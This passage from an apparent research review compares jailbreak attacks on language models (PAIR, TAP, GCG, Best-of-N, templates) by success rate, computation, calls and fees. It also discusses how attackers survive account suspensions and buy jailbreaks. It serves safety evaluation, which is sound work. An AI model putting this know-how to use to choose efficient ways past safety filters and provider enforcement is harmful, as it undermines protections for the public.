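Companies also serve some open-weight models through an API. For anyone who searches on a private copy of such a model, FLOPs measure most of the effort. But the host can add filters that the downloaded copy lacks, and Timm and colleagues note that providers of hosted models usually add further defences. An attacker can't test those in private, and is again limited in how many flagged calls they can make. An evaluator should therefore test the model and the service separately. Someone whose hardware can't run the model is in the same position as any other API customer, unless they can rent a bigger machine.

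An attacker with many accounts can survive many suspensions, so the scarce resource is whatever it takes to replace an account. Providers try to make replacement difficult. OpenAI asks its business customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages cover identity verification. Anthropic also starts some new API customers on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

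Clymer and colleagues convert the loss of an account into time. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try. Suppose a replacement takes two days and an account lasts for 20 flagged calls. For each success, an attack that draws 14 flags then requires 1.4 days of account replacement, and one that draws three requires 0.3 days. An evaluator can add this time to the novice's hours instead of reporting flagged calls separately.

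The number of answers an attacker needs can matter as much as who the attacker is. Someone who wants one dangerous answer cares about the chance of getting it at all. OpenAI's usual seven-day period before it cuts off a customer may be too long to stop them from getting that answer, although a filter could still block it. The best measure is ASR@B at the largest budget the attacker could use, reported separately for the most dangerous requests because a benchmark average could hide the one that matters.

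Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak takes three months to push the risk above the acceptable level, so the developer has time to respond within its target of one month. A response that took a month would be too late if the attacker needed only a few days.

For an attacker who wants thousands of less harmful answers, the number of flagged calls per success matters far more than the chance of success on any one request. In He and colleagues' experiments on Claude, there were three to 14 filtered calls per success. At that rate, 1,000 successes would draw roughly 3,000 to 14,000 flags, and few accounts would be likely to survive that many. A reusable jailbreak may also be worth developing at this volume.

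Attackers who can choose between models require another measure because, as Timm and colleagues warn, someone whom one model refuses may try another. If Grok and Claude can both help with a task, the attacker's cost is that of jailbreaking whichever is easier, however well Anthropic protects Claude. A high cost for one model still shows that its developer has done good work, but it deters only attackers who need something that the easier models can't do.

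Finally, someone might buy a finished jailbreak. The buyer spends no computation on the search and needs little skill, so money is the obvious measure. The cost of finding the jailbreak doesn't determine its price, because the seller can spread that cost over many buyers. For example, a seller could recover the $278 average cost of a Gemini search by selling the jailbreak to 50 people for less than $6 each. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case tries to keep the price up by buying jailbreaks on black markets whenever they become cheap enough for a novice to buy.

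The purchase price also leaves out how long the jailbreak keeps working. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours to cover newly discovered jailbreaks. If each purchase lasted one day, an attacker whose plan takes 20 days might have to buy 20, so dollars per day of working access would be a better measure than the price of one jailbreak. This match between measure and attacker also rests on argument, because neither the providers' policies nor the safety case includes market prices.

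## How published rankings change with the measure

Attackers who run short of different things may rank the same attacks differently, and a few studies publish enough figures to check when this happens. Ehghaghi and colleagues give both success rates and FLOPs, and He and colleagues give success rates at many call budgets. A smaller comparison comes from Brazil, where Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, recorded the time, queries and fees of three attacks on one model. *Escaping Alignment* adds a mathematical model of Best-of-N. Each of the four contains a pair that changes places:

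| Source | Comparison | Ahead by one measure | Ahead by another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Two attacks on Qwen3-4B, 200 requests, ten steps, ten runs | PAIR, by success rate (98% to 86%) | Templates, by computation at half success (21.2 to 31.3 TFLOP) |
| He and colleagues | Two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, 200 requests | TAP, at 5 target calls (60.5% to 43.5%) | Best-of-N, at 100 target calls (96.0% to 91.5%) |
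| Martignago and colleagues | Two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, 18 requests, up to 500 tries each | GPTFuzzer, by success rate (83% to 22%) | PAPILLON, by target calls (6,600 to 9,000) |
| *Escaping Alignment* | Two settings of Best-of-N, in a model fitted to Qwen2.5-3B | One response per variant, by target calls | Several responses per variant, by computation |

The change of unit alone causes the reversal only in the last row. In the other three rows, something else changes along with the unit or instead of it.

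### PAIR against templates

The table below shows the main results of Ehghaghi and colleagues. Each cell gives the success rate within ten steps, then C@0.5, the average computation in TFLOP at a 50% success rate. Tulu 3 appears at four stages of its training: the base model, then after training on example answers (SFT), on human preferences (DPO) and on problems with checkable answers (RLVR).

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
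|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-Base, 8B | 100% / 59.3 | 100% / 11.2 | 100% / 9.2 |
| Tulu3-SFT, 8B | 31% / ∞ | 42% / ∞ | 50% / 52.4 |
| Tulu3-DPO, 8B | 52% / 521.2 | 75% / 79.9 | 67% / 40.9 |
| Tulu3-RLVR, 8B | 54% / 503.6 | 79% / 72.4 | 90% / 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% / 20.0 | 99% / 15.5 | 99% / 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% / 173.7 | 97% / 33.9 | 98% / 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% / 399.7 | 97% / 38.9 | 94% / 22.8 |
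| Qwen3-4B | 36% / ∞ | 98% / 31.3 | 86% / 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% / 189.0 | 75% / 44.8 | 83% / 24.5 |

PAIR has a higher success rate than templates on Qwen3-4B, Tulu3-DPO and Qwen2.5-7B, but templates reach half success with less computation than PAIR on all nine models. GCG doesn't beat PAIR or templates on any model by either measure.

The two measures differ in what they count, attempts or FLOPs, and in when they apply. The success rate describes the end of the run, while C@0.5 describes the point partway through when the success rate reaches 50%. Dividing out the computation per step separates these two effects. A PAIR step takes about 1.4 times as much computation as a template step by the published formulas, or 1.2 times going by the results for Tulu3-Base, where the attacks succeeded almost at once. On Qwen3-4B, PAIR used 1.48 times as much computation to reach a 50% success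 rate, which means 5% to 21% more steps. On the other two models it took at least 20% more steps. Templates would therefore probably rank first at a 50% success rate even if one counted only target calls.

Changing the threshold reverses the ranking even when the unit stays the same. Templates never reached 90% on Qwen3-4B or 70% on Tulu3-DPO, while PAIR did, so PAIR would rank ahead in FLOPs at those thresholds. The templates may have levelled off early partly because of how the team ran them. The attack picks one of eight templates at random at each step, so ten steps cover only about six of them on average.

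Two of the three reversals also depend on the benchmark. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's lead in success rate shrinks to one percentage point on Tulu3-DPO (74% against 73%) and Qwen2.5-7B (94% against 93%), but it is still 13 points on Qwen3-4B (96% against 83%). However, PAIR's lead on Qwen3-4B would disappear if about one in eight of its successes on HarmBench were answers to harmless rewrites, which the judge couldn't detect.

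### When models change places

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. By either measure, the original is harder to break with GCG and the safety-trained version is harder to break with PAIR. With templates, breaking the safety-trained version takes 16% more computation at half success, but the success rates differ by only three percentage points, and by one point in the other direction on JailbreakBench. The choice of attack changes the order of these two models much more than the choice of measure does. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, which would not have trained the model to resist GCG's odd strings.

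Under PAIR, the ranking also changes with the computation spent, with the original model resisting better at low levels and the safety-trained one at higher levels. The type of request matters too. With templates, the safety-trained model does better on average, but it yields more risk per TFLOP than the original on cybercrime and other illegal activities. An evaluator who worries mainly about cybercrime could therefore reasonably prefer the original.

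One pair of models changes order when the measure is steps instead of computation. GCG needed 59.3 TFLOP to reach half success on Tulu3-Base and 20.0 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so Tulu3-Base looks about three times as hard to break by computation. But each GCG step takes about 5.4 times as much computation on Tulu3-Base, the larger model, so Qwen2.5-0.5B must have needed about 1.8 times as many steps.

The same correction weakens one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' main findings, that model size protects strongly against GCG and hardly at all against templates. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, computation at half success rises twentyfold for GCG and only 2.8-fold for templates. But nearly a factor of five in GCG's rise comes from the extra computation per step on a larger model. Measured in steps, the rise is about fourfold for GCG and 2.5-fold for templates, a much smaller difference.

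Across all nine models, the two measures mostly agree. Kendall's tau puts a number on this by taking every possible pair, subtracting the pairs that two rankings order oppositely from those they order alike, and dividing by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Between the success rate and C@0.5, tau is 0.78 for templates, 0.86 for GCG and 0.89 for PAIR. Ranking these models by success rate alone would therefore put most pairs in the same order as ranking them by C@0.5.

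### Five target calls or a hundred

He and colleagues' results show how much a ranking can move when the unit stays the same. These are average success rates, in percent, over five target models on JailbreakBench:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 65.4 | 77.2 |
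| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8 | 26.6 | 34.4 | 44.6 | 54.4 | 60.6 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 54.4 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 44.2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 39.8 |

PAIR ranks last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. The rank correlation (tau) is 0.50 between the rankings at 1 and 100 calls, and 0.96 between those at 50 and 100. A benchmark that stops at 50 calls would therefore give nearly the same order as one that stops at 100, but one that stops at five would not.

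This table omits template attacks because they run out of templates. On HarmBench, CodeAttack's eight templates succeeded on 90.7% of requests, averaged over the five targets. Only ReNeLLM did better, even though the other attacks had up to 100 calls. DeepInception, also a set of eight handwritten templates, averaged 24.1%, so an attack's type is a poor guide to its strength. CodeAttack's strength also depends on the target. Under a stricter judge, it reached 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

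The reversal between TAP and Best-of-N also depends on the target. With 100 calls on HarmBench, Best-of-N leads by 34 points on gpt-oss-20b, but TAP leads by 30.5 points on GPT-4o.

Switching the unit from target calls to attacker calls changes the ranking more than changing the budget does. Six attacks reached 60% success on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. When they are ranked by attacker calls instead of target calls, eight pairs keep their order and seven reverse, for a tau of 0.07. At 30% success, tau is −0.53. The two rankings in each comparison use the same attacks, target, judge and success threshold, so the difference comes from the unit.

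### Why the curves cross

An attack that leads early and trails later has a success curve that rises fast and then flattens. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the shape of such curves by differences between requests. In their model, each request has its own fixed chance of success per draw, and these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The share of requests that are still unanswered after N draws is then

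$$F(N)=\frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,\,b)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where B is the beta function and Γ the gamma function. For large N this is a power law, in which each doubling of N cuts the failures by the same factor. The smaller a is, the more requests have almost no chance of success, and the slower the failures fall.

In the first of two example attacks, a and b are both 0.25, so most requests are either very easy or nearly impossible. In the second, a is 1 and b is 9, so most requests have a modest chance of success.

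| Draws | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 36% |
| 36 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 85% | 92% |

The first attack quickly succeeds on the requests that are easy for it, then slows down. The second keeps succeeding on new requests and overtakes the first after about 36 draws. In He and colleagues' tests, Best-of-N behaves more like the second attack and TAP more like the first. The formula doesn't strictly apply to TAP, whose prompts build on earlier replies, but any attack slows down once only the requests that are hard for it are left.

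Feng and colleagues used this model to predict the success rate at 1,000 draws based on only 100 samples. Its average error was 1.66, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. An evaluator could use these forecasts to predict whether two curves will cross beyond the tested budget.

The forecast's reliability depends on whether the power law is right. Hughes and colleagues had also fitted a power law to Best-of-N, and the Kempner Institute's paper on scaling laws reported that the power law gives way to faster, exponential growth at large N. *Escaping Alignment* disputes both findings. Its experiments drew up to 10,000 variants of each of 400 requests on two Qwen2.5 models. A power law has a constant exponent, but in these experiments the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two draws to more than 2 at several hundred. The paper replaces the Beta distribution with one in which extremely hard requests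 are rarer.

On this account, the exponential growth comes from the size of the benchmark. Once attacks have succeeded on every other request, only the hardest remains. If each draw has a fixed chance p of succeeding on that request, the chance that all N draws fail is (1 − p)^N, which is exponential in N. In a check on random subsets, smaller sets reached this stage sooner, as the explanation predicts.

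When fitted on the first 100 draws and tested up to 10,000, the new model was off by a factor of about 1.2 in forecasting the share of surviving requests, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model on the two targets. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent, but it comes from small models, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the text. On the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 draws, by which point fewer than one request in 1,000 was left. The dispute therefore matters little for ranking attacks on a benchmark of 200 requests, but more for a provider that wants to forecast failures over millions of requests.

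The curves of two models can also cross because requests differ in difficulty. The fitted values in *Escaping Alignment* imply that Best-of-N would succeed on roughly 20% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 5% against Qwen2.5-3B at the first draw, and on about 86% and 97% after 100 draws. Requests vary much more in difficulty for Llama, so the attack succeeds on the easy ones right away but needs more draws for the hard ones. The experiments used a different noise level for each model, so these figures illustrate a crossing but don't show which model is safer.

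### Three attacks and several bills

Martignago and colleagues compared attacks that use very different resources. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also steers the model's attention towards the suffix. GPTFuzzer starts from 25 human-written jailbreak templates and uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to vary them. PAPILLON starts with no templates and writes prompts for each request separately. The last column below compares each ranking, from least to most resource use, with the ranking by success.

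| Measure | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON | AttnGCG | Tau with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 18 | 15 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Running time | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min | 6 h 26 min | 1 |
| Target responses | 9,000 | 6,600 | 18 | −1 |
| API fees | $0.47 | $2.70 | none | −0.33 |
| API fees and GPU rent at $2 an hour | $6.76 | $14.27 | $12.86 | 0.33 |

The paper gives no query count for AttnGCG, so the 18 is an estimate that counts one response to each finished suffix, as described in the test procedure. The last row is calculated from the running times because all three attacks ran the target on a local GPU. If GPU rent were above about $4.20 an hour, AttnGCG would become the most expensive.

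With only three attacks, tau can take just four values, and two random rankings agree perfectly one time in six. The signs are still informative because each has a traceable cause. The rankings by time and by success agree because GPTFuzzer does best on both. The rankings by target responses and by success disagree completely, partly because AttnGCG had only one chance per request to pass the judge, while the other two attacks had up to 500. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised a comparison of the same kind.

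PAPILLON made fewer target calls than GPTFuzzer because it stopped working on a request after a success, while GPTFuzzer made all 9,000 calls regardless. Per success, however, GPTFuzzer needed 600 calls and PAPILLON needed 1,650, so the ranking reverses again even though both measures count target calls.

The ranking by API fees depends on the number of requests. GPTFuzzer tries each new template on all 18 requests at once, so its $0.47 is close to a fixed cost. PAPILLON's fees are about 15 cents per request. For three requests or fewer, PAPILLON would cost less than GPTFuzzer, though it would probably have a lower success rate.

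Fang and colleagues covered many more attacks, rerunning 30 published methods on ten models. They plotted success against the average number of tokens per query and found that PAIR reached high success rates only with many tokens, while ReNeLLM did nearly as well with far fewer. They published this comparison only as a graph, without the numbers needed to calculate a tau.

Fang and colleagues' success rates show that the ranking of attacks depends strongly on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that revise prompts based on the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sample many variants. On GPT-5.1, the revising attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time and the sampling attacks 50.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only when a model's refusals reveal something useful. One attack, JAIL-CON-CIT, succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-5.1 and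 on none against gpt-oss-120b. No conversion of costs could produce a stable ranking of attacks across such models.

### One attack with two best settings

Best-of-N is the clearest example of a ranking that reverses when the unit of measurement changes, because the attack, the target and the judge can all stay the same. Drawing one response to each variant uses fewer target calls, while drawing several can use less computation (see the discussion of shared costs).

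The fitted values in *Escaping Alignment* can be used to calculate the size of this tradeoff. On a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B, with a 1,000-token prompt and a 250-token reply, sampling nine responses per variant takes about 42% more target calls than sampling one for the same chance of success, but about 59% less computation. With a 100-token prompt, sampling three responses per variant takes 11% more calls and 10% less computation than sampling one. Some repetition saves computation whenever reading the prompt takes more than about 5% of the computation for a reply, which at 250 tokens a reply means almost any prompt longer than a dozen tokens.

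The gain depends on leaving the judge's computation out of the count. If an 8-billion-parameter judge reads 2,000 tokens for every response, judging takes far more computation than this small target uses to read a prompt or write a reply. Sharing a prompt among responses then saves little, and the best number of responses per variant falls from nine to one or two.

Hughes and colleagues found that extra responses to the same variant didn't make their attack more efficient. They measured efficiency in samples, so extra responses could still make the attack more efficient when measured in FLOPs.

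### Judges, reruns and small gaps

Changing the judge, like changing the budget, can change which attack ranks higher. In the experiments for *Escaping Alignment*, a lenient automated judge flagged 4.4% of the responses as harmful, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same responses. If every request had the same chance of success, Best-of-N would need about 15 draws to reach a 50% chance of success under the lenient judge and about 230 under the strict one. A comparison at 100 draws could therefore rank Best-of-N above another attack under one judge and below it under the other. In an audit, people agreed with 14% of the lenient judge's flags and 79% of the strict judge's.

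He and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20b on JailbreakBench may show a ranking that depends on the measure. With Llama Guard 4 as the judge and a budget of 100 calls, Best-of-N had a success rate of 79% and TAP 56%. With GPT-4o as the judge and 20 calls, TAP led by 60% to 33%. A smaller budget can't have raised TAP's success rate, so its rise from 56% to 60% must be due to the judge or ordinary variation between runs. Best-of-N's fall could be due to the budget, the judge or both.

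The mismatch can also occur within one experiment. In the Brazilian comparison, PAPILLON would have made 7,000 queries if it had used 500 on each of its 14 failures, but it made only 6,600. It must have stopped early on at least one request that Llama Guard later scored as a failure, perhaps because PAPILLON's own judge had scored the response as a success.

A lead of less than about six points on one model is weak evidence that one attack is better, especially if the figures come from different papers, because repeated measurements of the same attack can differ by about that much. In their paper, He and colleagues printed the HarmBench results for Best-of-N twice, once for each choice of attacker model. Best-of-N doesn't use an attacker model and the text describes these results as unchanged, yet the two sets differ by up to 6.5 points on a single target. The success rates in Fang and colleagues'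 reruns were on average 5.7 points above or below those originally published.

He and colleagues also estimated uncertainty by resampling the set of requests 2,000 times. The overall shapes of the curves stayed the same, but some of the uncertainty ranges overlapped at individual budgets. These ranges leave out variation between runs and between judges, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A reversal is convincing only if each attack has a large enough lead at some point. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP leads Best-of-N at five calls by 17 points, or 34 requests out of 200, which is hard to attribute to luck. At 100 calls, Best-of-N leads by only nine requests, so the results on that model show that it catches up with TAP but not that it overtakes it. The average over five targets is stronger evidence of a reversal, since Best-of-N finishes seven points ahead on JailbreakBench and 11 ahead on HarmBench,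 though mostly because of the two gpt-oss models.

Some published changes of rank depend on very small differences. Across GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP overtakes ReNeLLM by one point at 15 calls and falls behind again by 0.3 points at 20 calls, a difference of one success in 300 attempts. In the table of budgets, PAIR takes third place at five calls by only 2.6 points over Best-of-N. In the Brazilian comparison, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 11 more of the 18 requests than PAPILLON, a gap too large to be chance. PAPILLON succeeded on four requests and AttnGCG on one, and a gap that large would arise about a third of the time between two equally good attacks.
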